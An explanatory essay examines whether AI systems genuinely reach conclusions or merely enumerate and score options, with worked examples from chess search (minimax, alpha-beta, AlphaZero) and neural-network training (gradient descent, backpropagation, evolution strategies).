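# Can AI systems reach conclusions, or do they only list and rank options?

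## The argument and its premises

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems answer questions, play games, write computer code and prove theorems, and people often say that such a system "concluded" something. Some writers think this is a mistake. In its simplest form, their argument is that a computer never concludes anything because it only goes through possible options, scores each one and follows the path with the highest score. The dispute is about whether anything a machine does counts as inference, the step from premises or evidence to a conclusion. Philosophers have argued about versions of this question since the 1960s, and it has since reached newspaper columns because of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

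Set out in steps, the argument has three premises:

1. An AI system works by generating options and scoring them.
2. Its output is the highest-scoring option, or the highest-scoring path through a series of options.
3. Reaching a conclusion is something other than selecting the highest-scoring option.

Therefore, AI systems do not reach conclusions.

An option, or candidate, is any move, word, answer or plan that a system might choose. A score is a number the system uses to compare options. Premises 1 and 2 describe machines, and anyone who knows how a given machine works can check whether they are true of it. Premise 3 is about what reaching a conclusion consists of, which engineering alone cannot settle.

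The argument has a gap, because one system can do two different activities. Premise 1 therefore has to mean that the system only generates and scores options. Premise 3 is also stronger than it appears. A doctor who weighs four possible diagnoses and settles on the most likely one has selected an option, and most people would say that she has also reached a conclusion. A defender of the argument needs to explain in advance what the doctor does that the machine does not, because otherwise the standard tends to change. In *Einstein, Churchill, and AI*, Leslie (2026) complains that sceptics used to deny that AI could reason, but now say they meant something else by the word because AI has solved mathematical problems that had defeated specialists for decades.

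### Who makes the argument

Published versions of the argument rarely contain all three premises, and some contradict one of them. Barnett (2026) gives the most literal statement of premise 1 in a local newspaper column, *The Big IF/THEN*. He writes that neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI, calculate probabilities by "successively considering IF/THEN scenarios", layer upon layer. But Barnett thinks that people decide in the same way. A driver at a red light, for example, works through what will happen if she stops, if the road is empty, or if a police car is watching. The difference he sees is that machines lack imagination and feeling, so he accepts premise 1 but does not use premise 3.

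Gleb Lisikh, a researcher and IT manager, comes closest to the argument's conclusion. In a column that shortens his long November 2025 essay, *The Hollow Heart of AI*, he states that language models "don't manipulate premises and reach conclusions". He argues that a conclusion can be trusted only if it is deduced or checked against the world, and that a language model does neither because it merely predicts the next word. His reasoning does not involve ranking options. His claim also doesn't cover all AI systems, since he names AI that follows explicit logical rules as one of several routes to authentic machine thinking.

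In the online post *Why AI Cannot Innovate*, Davies argues that a computer can either reproduce what has been most popular among humans or "create everything without discrimination", like a monkey at a typewriter, with no way to find the one good manuscript in the heap. Citing the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, Davies adds that people do have a way to find it, though nobody knows how it works. This complaint, that machines cannot tell good options from bad ones, is nearly the reverse of the numbered argument, in which picking out the best option is the one thing machines do. Ng and Ng take a similar position for business readers in *Understanding AI's potential*, writing that AI "does not give you answers. It generates options", and that people must do the selecting. Ng and Ng accept half of premise 1 and reject premise 2.

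The ranking version has an older and more careful source in Dreyfus (1965), *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation paper. It contrasted human thought with trial and error and with exhaustive enumeration, which means producing and examining the possibilities one by one. His later book, *What Computers Can't Do*, calls this "counting out" and contrasts it with "zeroing in". The evidence was a chess player's spoken commentary, in which the player first noticed an undefended rook and only then worked out moves. A chess program of the period once went through 26,000 alternatives for a single move, while a human player can consider 100 or perhaps 200. Dreyfus inferred that the human must be doing something besides considering alternatives.

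Dreyfus also foresaw the reply that the player had counted unconsciously. He asked why, if unconscious counting is so good, the player switches to slow, conscious counting on reaching the rook. He allowed that this proves nothing and only shifts the burden of proof. The argument gives premise 3 some support by making it plausible that people often reach a judgement without listing anything. But his chess players count out as well as zero in, so listing options is part of human thinking too. Premise 1 was true of the programs he studied because their programmers had written the listing in. Nobody writes such a procedure into a neural network, and whether a network has one anyway needs separate inquiry.

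### Permutation, recombination and prediction

In another popular version of the argument, AI systems rearrange material rather than rank options. An essayist who writes as Ephektikoi calls a language model's output permutation, "the same pieces in new orders", and argues that everything in it was already in the training text in some form.

In mathematics, a permutation is an ordering of given items in which every item appears exactly once. Three items have six permutations. Twenty have 20 × 19 × 18 × ... × 1, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, and a computer that went through a billion every second would need about 77 years to finish. The word fits problems whose options are orderings, such as the sequence in which a van should make twenty deliveries, but it fits very little of machine learning. A language model can repeat a word, leave out almost all the others and vary the length of its output, none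 of which a permutation allows. Training changes the values of numbers in the model rather than their order.

There are also far more possible texts than permutations. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are roughly 10⁹⁴ strings of twenty words, which is more than any machine could list. So a language model does not write a twenty-word sentence by listing every possible sentence and choosing the best, and premise 1 is false if it means that the model does this.

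Ephektikoi uses "permutation" in what the essay calls its everyday sense, which amounts to recombination. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same point in academic terms, saying that people use language models to access and recombine patterns from content to which humans have already given meaning. How much this establishes depends on the size of the pieces, which the phrase "in some form" leaves open. If the pieces are words, the claim is true of nearly every sentence anyone has spoken, just as a new mathematical proof consists of old symbols. If they are whole sentences or arguments, the claim is substantial and may well be false.

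Writers often switch within a paragraph between three separate claims: that AI systems only list and rank options, that they only predict the likely word, and that they only recombine old text. Evidence against one does not necessarily refute the others. A chess program lists and ranks moves without predicting any words. A program that shuffled old newspaper sentences at random would recombine text without ranking anything.

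### The minimum vocabulary

The more technical versions of the argument require a few terms. A neural network is a long calculation that turns input numbers into output numbers. Its weights, which *How Science Works* (Highfield, 2026) describes as the strength of the connections between the network's "neurons", determine how it does this. A large network has billions of weights. Training sets them. In the usual method, gradient descent, a program computes how the error in the network's output changes with each weight, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After training, the model is run, normally with its weights fixed. Engineers call this stage "inference", but the term has little to do with drawing conclusions here, which causes some confusion in this debate.

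A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One forward pass is one run through the network's fixed sequence of calculations, and in most language models it produces a probability for every possible next token. A decoding rule turns those probabilities into a single token. The program then appends the token to the text and repeats the process, as *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) describes. "Next-token prediction" can refer to training, in which the network predicts the next token of an existing text, or to running the model, in which it continues from its own earlier output. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) warns that critics use the two meanings interchangeably.

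A chain of thought is the text a model writes before its final answer. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned to write a long chain of thought, usually through reinforcement learning (training by reward). This text can read like a person working through a problem, but researchers interviewed by Quanta Magazine (2026) doubt that it is necessarily an accurate record of how the model reached its answer.

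Unless it has a search tool, a trained model works from its weights and the text it is given, with no archive of sentences to scan. Davies describes a popular but mistaken picture, in which a chatbot that is asked about being cold scans the internet for sentences beginning "If you're cold you should" and tallies what came next. A tally would have no results for a sentence that nobody had written before, whereas weights produce some output for any input. What kind of regularity the weights capture needs investigation.

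### The academic version

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, give the prediction claim its most rigorous form. They picture the vocabulary's tokens as points in a network, joined by links with learned probabilities. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token and the program draws one. Repeating this produces a walk through the network, which is the answer. They argue that nothing in this procedure separates true continuations from false ones, because both come from the same distribution, and that changing the decoding rule only changes how the program draws from it. In their view, a model's "conclusion" is merely "the terminal state of a stochastic trajectory", the point where a partly random walk ends.

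Quattrociocchi and colleagues also deny that language models reach conclusions, but their argument does not use premises 1 and 2. They treat a language model as a random walk, which does not always take the highest-scoring step. In their history, the older technology of search engines ranked documents and left readers to judge them, while a language model gives a single finished answer. They object that language models do not evaluate, whereas the numbered argument objects that models only evaluate and select.

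*Beyond Epistemia* (2026), a reply, argues that the picture of a walk is too crude, because each probability depends on an evolving context and many layers of computation, with no fixed links between one word and the next. Quattrociocchi and colleagues do let the probabilities depend on the whole preceding text, which weakens the objection but also their own case. Their description then fits any process that produces text one word at a time with some randomness, arguably including a person talking, so it cannot show that no evaluation went into the probabilities.

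*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the term "Redescription Fallacy" for the general error of describing a system as mere statistics, linear algebra or next-token prediction and inferring from that description alone that the system must lack some mental capacity. Cheng (2025), in *Why Cannot Large Language Models Ever Make True Correct Reasoning?*, makes this kind of inference when he claims that the working principle of language models means they can never perform true reasoning. The description may be accurate and the capacity may be missing, but showing that the capacity is missing requires experiments on trained models.

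A model's training objective is weaker evidence about whether it can reach conclusions than it looks. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* argues that, because training is token prediction from start to finish, any implicit beliefs a model has could only concern correlations between tokens. Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, accepts that models are trained this way but denies that it makes them only token predictors. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) gives the example of a model that outputs "Neil Armstrong" because the name is the most common completion of the sentence. That explanation is persuasive for a sentence that thousands of people have written, but much less so for a question that nobody has asked before. *Language and Thought* (2025) argues that even if a model answered by copying a passage from its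 training data, choosing the right passage would itself be a very difficult inference problem. If that is correct, premise 3 is wrong to treat selecting and inferring as alternatives.

### Four places where ranking might occur

Listing and ranking might happen in any of four places in an AI system. Premise 1 treats the system as a single process, but the premise can be true of one place and false of another.

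Training comes first. It might consist of trying many versions of a network and keeping the best, or it might work in some other way. Knowing how training works would explain how the model got its weights, but not what the finished model does with a question.

Ranking might also occur inside one forward pass. The network could represent several possible answers and weigh them against one another before it produces any word, or it could arrive at a single answer without representing any others. Researchers cannot tell which from the program's source code, so they have to examine the internal activity of trained models.

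Premise 1 holds almost by definition each time a model chooses a token, because the forward pass ends in a list of all the tokens, each with a score. Premise 2 depends on the decoding rule. Suppose someone asks a model whether 391 is a prime number, and "No" receives a probability of 97 percent and "Yes" 2 percent. This ranking does not explain why "No" scored so well. It would be the same whether the network found that 391 is 17 times 23, stored the fact in training, or tends to output "No" for any large number.

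Finally, an outer program can have a model generate fifty complete answers, score each and return the best. Premises 1 and 2 are then plainly true of the combined system. Turing Award winner Richard Sutton regards this kind of arrangement as an achievement. In remarks reported by The Decoder, he argues that ordinary generative models do not evaluate their own output as they run, whereas systems that can check a proof step or test a piece of code can select better solutions and pursue them, which makes them capable of true discovery. Each token of the returned answer was chosen from a scored list, and the whole answer was then chosen from another, even if neither training nor the forward pass involved any ranking.

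## Search programs that list options and score them

A program that compares fifty finished answers is a search program, a type that programmers have written since the 1950s. Search programs generate options explicitly, evaluate them and use the results to decide where to look next or what to choose. Premises 1 and 2 fit these programs better than they fit other systems, but even here the successful ones work well in large part because they leave most of the options unexamined.

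### The Logic Theorist

The first well-known search program, the Logic Theorist, looked for proofs. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote it in the mid-1950s, and Newell and Simon presented it at the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* entry says attendees considered the program a remarkable achievement. According to Skycak's *The First Wave of AI*, it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, a landmark book on mathematical logic, and found some new and more elegant proofs.

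Skycak explains the method with the statement "if a number ends in 8, then it is even". A program starts from the assumption that a number ends in 8 and lists every conclusion that its rules allow. It then does the same from each of those conclusions, and repeating this produces a branching tree of possible steps. One branch reaches the conclusion that the number is even, and the path to it (the number ends in 8, so it is divisible by 2, so it is even) is the proof. The Logic Theorist worked mostly in the other direction, from the theorem back towards statements it already had, but its search also formed a branching tree.

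This fits premise 1 only in part. The program lists options, but it does not have to score them, because a path either connects the assumptions to the theorem or does not. Each option is also a possible conclusion that follows from earlier statements by a valid rule. Since the listed items are themselves inferences, it is hard to say that the program lists options instead of drawing inferences, though someone may still deny that the program itself concludes anything.

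Such trees are hard to search because they are so large. If ten rules apply at every step, there are a million possible six-step paths and a trillion twelve-step ones. To reduce the number, researchers use heuristics, which are rules of thumb that usually save effort but don't guarantee a solution. A heuristic that discards seven of the ten options at each step leaves 729 six-step paths and about 531,000 twelve-step ones, but it may discard the only path that works.

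Heuristics were central to the Logic Theorist. *The Logic Theory Machine*, the 1956 RAND paper that introduced the program, contrasts these methods with the systematic algorithms computers ordinarily used and compares them to methods seen in human problem-solving. Twenty years later, in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon chose heuristic search as one of two examples of what their science had learned. They added that researchers can inspect a program's inner workings, and that a few runs of a theorem prover are enough to show why its search through the tree of possible steps fails.

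### Minimax

In a two-player game, the opponent chooses every second move. The standard way to search the tree of possible moves is minimax. Suppose a program can play move A or move B, and the opponent has two possible replies to each. The program scores the four resulting positions, with higher numbers being better for the program. The replies to A lead to positions worth 3 and 5, and the replies to B to positions worth 2 and 9.

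The program works backwards from these four scores. The opponent wants the score to be low, so it would answer A with the reply worth 3 and B with the reply worth 2. Move A is therefore worth 3 to the program and move B is worth 2, and the program plays A. In symbols:

max(min(3, 5), min(2, 9)) = max(3, 2) = 3

The program rejects B, the only move that could lead to the highest score in the tree, 9. Minimax picks the move with the best result that the opponent cannot prevent, not the move that leads to the highest score, so premise 2 needs rewording even for the kind of program it fits best. The number 3 also summarises a short argument for A. The program gets at least 3 whatever the opponent replies to A, but B allows a reply that leaves it with 2. A is therefore the correct choice if the four scores are correct.

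### Alpha-beta pruning

The program can reach this decision without looking at the 9. After working out that A is worth 3, it turns to B and finds that the first reply leads to a position worth 2. The opponent can choose that reply, so B is worth at most 2, and the other reply cannot change the decision. Skipping branches this way is called alpha-beta pruning, and it always gives the same value as a full minimax search.

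How many positions the program can skip depends on the order in which it examines them. If it had reached the 9 before the 2, it would have had to examine both. If it had started with B, it would have had to examine all four positions.

In chess, where a player typically has about 35 legal moves, the difference is enormous. A tree that goes four moves deep, two for each side, has 35⁴ final positions, or about 1.5 million. With ideal pruning, in which the best move always comes first, the program needs to examine only about 2,450. The count has a simple explanation:

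- To show that its chosen move achieves its value, the program needs one good move of its own at each turn, but it has to consider all 35 of the opponent's replies. That makes 35 × 35 = 1,225 final positions.
- To show that no other move does better, it has to consider all 35 of its own moves at each turn, but only one good reply to each. That makes another 1,225.
- One position belongs to both groups, so the total is 2,449.

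At a depth of eight moves, ideal pruning reduces the number of final positions to evaluate from 2.25 trillion to about 3 million. A program that orders moves perfectly can therefore search eight moves ahead with about twice the work of an unpruned four-move search.

Perfect ordering would require knowing the best moves before searching for them, so programs estimate which moves are likely to be best. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how Stockfish, which won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship, did this. It ran a shallow search first and used the results to order the moves for a deeper one. It also prioritized promising captures and moves that had worked well elsewhere in the tree. *Computer Chess and Search* describes an earlier example, Mac Hack Six, a 1967 program that was better than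 most casual players. It had more sophisticated move ordering than its predecessors and a memory table that stored the values of positions it met more than once.

Stockfish also used shortcuts that could go wrong, such as null-move pruning, in which the program checks what would happen if a player passed instead of moving. If the position would still be so good for that player that the opponent would never have allowed it, the program drops the branch, since a real move should be at least as good as a pass. This is nearly always true in chess, but in some positions every move makes things worse, so null-move pruning, unlike alpha-beta pruning, can skip a branch that matters.

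### Evaluation functions and Deep Blue

The worked example assumed the program already had its four scores, but in a real chess game a program can rarely follow the tree to the end. *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number of possible chess positions at about 10⁴⁷. A machine that examined 500 million positions a second would need about 6 × 10³⁰ years to examine them all. So the program stops at some depth and estimates who is ahead. It does this with an evaluation function, which is a formula that turns a position into a number.

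For decades, people wrote these formulas by hand. The usual form is a weighted sum:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + ...

Each f measures a feature of the position, such as the pieces each side has left, how freely they can move or how safe the king is. Each w sets how much that feature counts. Silver and colleagues explain that programmers trusted such a formula only in quiet positions, with no captures or checks pending. If a player's queen has just taken a pawn and the opponent is about to take the queen, a simple count of pieces would show that player to be a pawn ahead. Stockfish therefore played out the captures before it applied the formula.

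The most famous program of this type was IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) gives its speed as 200 million positions a second, compared with 2 a second for Kasparov. At that speed, Deep Blue would have needed just over a ten-thousandth of a second to go through the 26,000 alternatives that Dreyfus had considered so significant in the 1960s.

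Deep Blue's designers treated speed as secondary, according to Hsu (1999) in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*. Each of the machine's special-purpose chips searched 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. The team could have made the chips faster, but it cared more about how much chess knowledge would fit on each one. It wanted to include the evaluation terms found in chess books, and others to cover the known weaknesses of chess computers. People selected the features and wrote the rules of the search. Hsu reports that they also changed the weights of positional features between games during the match.

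The engineers' changes between games support a sceptic's case better than the 200 million positions do. Deep Blue might score a position highly in one game that it would have scored poorly in the previous one, because an engineer had changed a number overnight. Much of the judgement behind its moves was human judgement written down in advance. The individual moves are harder to credit to the engineers, since each depended on combining many millions of evaluations, which nobody on the team could have done. But Deep Blue's knowledge was certainly narrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry observes that human children with no chess expertise would have beaten it at an unfamiliar variant of chess.

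### AlphaZero's tree search

DeepMind's AlphaZero, which plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), also searches a tree, but a trained neural network replaces the handwritten formula and the rules for ordering moves. For a given position, the network outputs a probability for each possible move, which helps guide the search. It also estimates the result of the game from that position as a value between −1 and +1, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win.

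The search, known as Monte Carlo tree search, repeats the same routine many times. It starts from the current position and picks one move after another until it reaches a position that is not yet in its tree. The network evaluates that position once, and the program adds it to the tree. The program then goes back along the path and updates each move's average value and the number of times the search has tried it.

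To pick a move at each step, Silver and colleagues say, AlphaZero favours moves with a high value, a high probability from the network and few visits so far. The formula, which AlphaZero took over from its predecessor AlphaGo Zero, gives each move *a* the score

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Here Q(a) is the average value so far after move *a*, and P(a) is the probability the network gives that move. N is the total number of visits to all moves from the position, n(a) is the number of visits to *a*, and c sets how much the search explores. The second part of the formula is a bonus that is larger for moves with a high P(a) and shrinks as a move gets more visits.

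The following invented example uses c = 1 and a position from which the search has already made 100 visits.

| Move | P: network's probability | n: visits so far | Q: average value | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 79 | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.175 |
| B | 0.30 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.143 | 0.193 |
| C | 0.09 | 1 | −0.40 | 0.450 | 0.050 |
| D | 0.01 | 0 | 0 (no visits yet) | 0.100 | 0.100 |

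The search tries B next. A has the better average, but B has had fewer visits than the network's probability for it would justify. C scored badly on its only visit, so the search leaves it for later. The program has not examined D at all, because the network gave it a probability of only 1 percent. If D is a brilliant sacrifice, the search will discover that late or not at all.

When its time runs out, AlphaZero plays the move it has visited most often. Here that would be A, even though B has the highest score at that moment. The scores guide which moves the program visits, and good moves get more visits, so Premise 2 is roughly true of AlphaZero. But "follows the highest-scoring path" is a loose description of how it chooses.

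AlphaZero also averages the values it finds instead of taking the minimum and maximum. In the minimax example, a plain average would wrongly favor B, giving it 5.5 and A only 4. The search avoids this by visiting the opponent's better replies more often. If nine visits in ten go to the stronger reply, A averages 3.2 and B averages 2.7, so A is ahead again. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging suits a neural network because its occasional large errors tend to cancel out across many positions, whereas minimax can carry the worst error to the top of the tree.

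AlphaZero started with random weights and no chess knowledge beyond the rules. It played 44 million training games against itself, running 800 rounds of search before each move. Training adjusted the network to bring its values closer to the results of the games and its probabilities closer to the visit counts from the search. The network thus learned to immediately propose the moves that had previously taken 800 rounds to find, and the next search started from better proposals.

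### How much searching the network saves

AlphaZero beat Stockfish 8 in a 100-game match at one minute per move, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. DeepMind (2018) later gave the figures as 60,000 and roughly 60 million.

ChessBase's *The full AlphaZero paper is published at long last* recounts complaints that AlphaZero had run on a "supercomputer" in the match and that Stockfish had been given far too little memory. DeepMind then ran a longer match with more generous conditions for Stockfish, which Chess.com covered in *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*. AlphaZero still dominated with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, and Stockfish began to outscore it only when given thirty times as long as AlphaZero. With a tenth of the time, AlphaZero would have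 examined about one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish examined.

A program that examines fewer positions can still do as much computation. AlphaZero ran on four of Google's specialised AI chips, and evaluating one position with a large neural network takes far more arithmetic than adding up a handwritten formula. The comparison does show that a program can play better while listing far fewer options, if it is good at choosing which ones to list. Monte Carlo tree search alone would not have been enough, since earlier chess programs that used it without such a network were much weaker than alpha-beta programs. In Go, according to *Learning to Play*, nobody managed to write successful heuristics by hand, so programs had to learn them.

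Silver and colleagues call AlphaZero's selective search "arguably a more 'human-like' approach". It resembles the "zeroing in" that Dreyfus thought computers lacked, because the network picks out a few promising moves before the program explores any of them. But AlphaZero still examines far more positions than a person does. VentureBeat reported that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said a grandmaster probably looks at only about 100 positions per decision. At 80,000 positions a second, AlphaZero examined 4.8 million in its minute per move, which is about 48,000 times as many as the grandmaster but nearly 900 times fewer than Stockfish.

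### Chess engines in 2026

In 2017, Silver and colleagues wrote that alpha-beta programs with neural networks had been unable to compete with programs that used faster, handwritten evaluation. In August 2020, the Stockfish developers added a neural network designed for speed. After each move, the program recalculates only part of the evaluation. The network gives each position a value, and alpha-beta search uses that value as it used the handwritten one. Version 16.1, released in 2024, removed the handwritten evaluation, according to its release notes.

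In the Computer Chess Index (2026), Stockfish's rating in fast games rose from 3158 for version 11, the last without the network, to 3326 for version 12. A player with that lead can expect to score about 72 percent against the weaker one. In the slowest games, the rating rose by only 90 points. Other changes to the program may account for some of the difference, but a smaller gain in slower games is what one would expect if better judgement and deeper search can partly replace each other.

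On the fastest hardware, Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, searches more than 500 million positions a second, over twice as many as Deep Blue did. Its successor, Stockfish 19, has another new network and, according to its developers, consistently finishes first in engine championships. So the strongest chess programs still list and score options, and premise 1 is true of their search. But it does not explain the scores, which come from a network that turns one position into one number without generating any further moves. Some chess networks even play well with no tree search. Nobody wrote down what such a network should look for, so its skill has to come from training.

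## How training adjusts a neural network

Nearly all large neural networks get most of their weights from gradient descent, which adjusts a single set of weights without trying others for comparison. If training meant trying many sets of weights and keeping the best, every neural network's abilities would come from listing and ranking, and premise 1 would be true of how the network came about. Other methods do try and compare different sets of weights, and some of these have recently worked on large language models.

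### Loss and gradient

Training uses a number called the loss to measure how wrong a network's output is on training examples. Lower is better. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next in the training text. A probability of 25 percent gives a loss of about 1.39, and 50 percent gives about 0.69. The text already contains the right continuation, so the model does not write several for a program to grade.

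The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight. Each slope is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases and the others stay the same. A positive slope means that the weight should go down, and a negative slope means that it should go up. So the update rule is

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

where the step size, also called the learning rate, is a small positive number.

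Take a model with a single weight, which predicts y = w × x. The only training example has x = 2 and y = 6, so the right weight is 3, but training starts from w = 1. The loss is the squared error, (2w − 6)², and calculus gives its slope as 4 × (2w − 6). With a step size of 0.1, the first two updates go like this:

| | w | Prediction | Squared error | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 16 | −16 |
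| After one step | 2.6 | 5.2 | 0.64 | −3.2 |
| After two steps | 2.92 | 5.84 | 0.026 | −0.64 |

The program never tested an alternative value of w against the current one. It also did not use the error of 16, because the update rule contains only the gradient.

Someone defending the argument could reply that a slope is really a comparison, and this is partly right. A program could estimate the slope by also trying w = 1.001, which gives an error of about 15.984. That is 0.016 less than before, for a change of 0.001 in the weight, so the slope is about −16. The gradient therefore contains the same information as a comparison between two neighbouring candidates. But the program gets it from a formula, without running the second candidate. This saves almost no computation with one weight, but it makes training feasible with billions of them.

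### Backpropagation and the cost of enumeration

In a network with many layers, an early weight affects the loss only through the layers after it. Backpropagation computes the slope of the loss with respect to each weight by starting from the loss and working backwards through the layers.

Suppose the model now has two weights in a row. It multiplies the input 2 by u = 1, which gives 2, and then multiplies that by v = 2, which gives a prediction of 4. The target is still 6, so the squared error is 4. Going backwards:

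- The slope of the error with respect to the prediction is 2 × (4 − 6) = −4.
- The weight v multiplies an intermediate value of 2, so its slope is −4 × 2 = −8.
- The intermediate value is itself multiplied by v, so the slope there is also −4 × 2 = −8.
- The weight u multiplies the input of 2, so its slope is −8 × 2 = −16.

The program computed the −4 once and used it for both weights. With a step size of 0.01, u becomes 1.16 and v becomes 2.08. The prediction rises to about 4.83 and the error falls to about 1.38.

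This reuse limits the computation needed in large networks. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) describes the general result, known as the cheap gradient principle. Computing the gradient takes at most a constant multiple of the computation needed for the function itself, and the constant does not depend on the number of weights. However, the method uses more memory because, as *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) explains, the program has to store intermediate results on the way forward to use them on the way back.

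A network with 1,000 weights is tiny by current standards. Trying every combination of just ten values per weight would take 10¹⁰⁰⁰ forward passes. Nudging one weight at a time to measure its slope would take 1,001 forward passes for each update. Backpropagation finds the direction to adjust all 1,000 weights with only a few times the computation of one forward pass. Training repeats this many times, but even a million updates would take only as much computation as a few million forward passes.

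### Whether gradient descent is a search

Researchers often describe gradient descent as a search through the space of possible weights. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) lists it as an example of "structured multi-step search". This description is right in a broad sense, because the values 1, 2.6 and 2.92 are all possible weights, and what the program computes at each one determines the next value. Someone who turns a shower tap until the water is warm is also searching in this sense, but that doesn't mean the person can only list and rank temperatures.

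A chess program ranks several available moves by their scores, while gradient descent has only one current set of weights, which it replaces at every step. It outputs the last set it reached, whereas premise 2 would require it to output the best set it visited. In the one-weight example, a step size of 0.3 would take w from 1 to 5.8 and then to −0.92, while the error rose from 16 to 31 and then to 61. The rule would keep going because it does not compare the new weight with the old one and reject the worse.

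People do make that comparison when they choose the step size, usually by trying several and seeing which works best. After two steps of the same example, the error is 2.07 with a step size of 0.05, 0.026 with 0.1 and 61 with 0.3, so 0.1 works best. Engineers also save copies of a network during training and keep the one that does best on examples held back for testing. Premises 1 and 2 are true of both practices. But *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) also describes other methods, which choose settings by computing a gradient for the settings themselves.

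In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained language models with reinforcement learning and found that the models made little progress unless the learning rate and the penalty for drifting away from the original model were almost exactly right. So they tried a small grid of values for every model and kept the best run. The final models would have been worse without this ranking, but it chose only those two settings, and the billions of weights in each run still came from computed updates.

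### Evolution strategies

Qiu and colleagues used those runs as a baseline for evolution strategies, a family of methods from the 1970s that generate and score sets of weights directly. A program makes copies of the current network and adds random noise to each copy's weights. It scores every copy on the task, then moves the original weights towards the noise in the copies that did well and away from the noise in those that did badly.

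The one-weight model shows what the scores do. Starting from w = 1, suppose the random draws are +1 and −1, and the program scales them down by half, so that the two copies have w = 1.5 and w = 0.5. Their squared errors are 9 and 25. Converted to a standard scale, the better copy scores +1 and the worse one −1. The program multiplies each draw by its score and takes the average:

((+1) × (+1) + (−1) × (−1)) / 2 = 1

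With a step size of 1, w moves from 1 to 2, where the error is 4. Premise 1 is true of this procedure, since it creates candidates and scores them. Premise 2 is false of it, because the program moves to a value that neither copy had instead of keeping the better copy. The procedure uses the candidates to measure the slope when computing it directly is difficult or computationally demanding.

Most researchers thought the method would not work for large models. Earlier projects had used 10,000 or more copies per round on networks with a few million weights at most. Qiu and colleagues used 30 copies on models with up to 8 billion weights. Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

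Evolution strategies raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen-2.5, an openly available language model, from 31.2 to 66.8 percent, while the best reinforcement-learning run reached 55.1 percent. On the smallest version, with half a billion weights, evolution strategies raised accuracy from 0.1 to 14.4 percent, while reinforcement learning never got above 0.5 percent. Across seven models, evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 to 21.4 for the reinforcement-learning methods. Every method had the same number of attempts at training puzzles.

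These differences are large, but they come mostly from one kind of puzzle. It is also unclear why 30 random directions are enough in a space with billions of dimensions, though Qiu and colleagues suggest that only a small number of directions may matter for a given task. Every model in the experiment had already been trained on text with gradient descent, so evolution strategies only had to improve an existing network.

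Gan and Isola tested how much that starting point matters, using a method that fits the argument even better. Their program makes 5,000 versions of a trained language model by adding random noise to its weights, scores each version and keeps the best 50, which then vote on every answer. It uses no gradient and no sequence of steps. With the same training computation, the method mostly matched or beat evolution strategies and two standard reinforcement-learning methods on models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. Some of the gain came from better-formatted answers rather than better reasoning, and Gan and Isola say the same was true of some of the methods they compared it with.

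The same approach fails without the earlier training. In a small experiment, Gan and Isola had a network predict how a curve continues, and tried 1,000 random changes to its weights. When the network was untrained, the changes made almost no difference, and none produced anything close to a good prediction. After training on several kinds of curve, some of the changed networks continued a straight line well. Improved versions were also more common near the weights of larger language models than near those of smaller ones. So generating and ranking can complete the training once gradient descent has brought the weights to a region where good options are common. Similarly, AlphaZero's search can examine few moves because its network proposes good ones.

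### Guess and check

In the purest form of training by enumeration, a program draws every weight at random, checks whether the network gets all the training examples right, and discards the network if it doesn't. In 2023, Chiang, Ni and colleagues reported in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* that networks found this way did about as well on new examples as networks trained by gradient descent.

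Chiang and colleagues wanted to know why large networks generalize (do well on examples they have not seen), not to propose a practical method. A large network can fit its training examples in many ways, and most researchers thought gradient descent favoured the ways that generalize. Chiang and colleagues used LeNet, an early image-recognition network, with more than 10,000 weights. They drew each weight at random from between −1 and 1 and trained the network to tell apart two kinds of image, using only 2 to 32 examples. A network of this size can get every training image right and all 10,000 test images wrong. The networks with randomly drawn weights rarely did anything like that, which suggests that the way a network is built already favours solutions that generalize.

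Chiang and colleagues compared only networks with similar losses, a weakness they acknowledge in their slides. Without that restriction, gradient descent would have done much better, because random guessing mostly finds networks with higher losses. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the starting weights were also a problem. They were so large that the gradient almost vanished as soon as the network got its training images right, and learning practically stopped. Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, training 2,000 networks with each method. With the original starting weights, gradient descent scored 83.6 percent on new images and guessing 82.8. With standard starting weights, gradient descent scored 96.3 percent.

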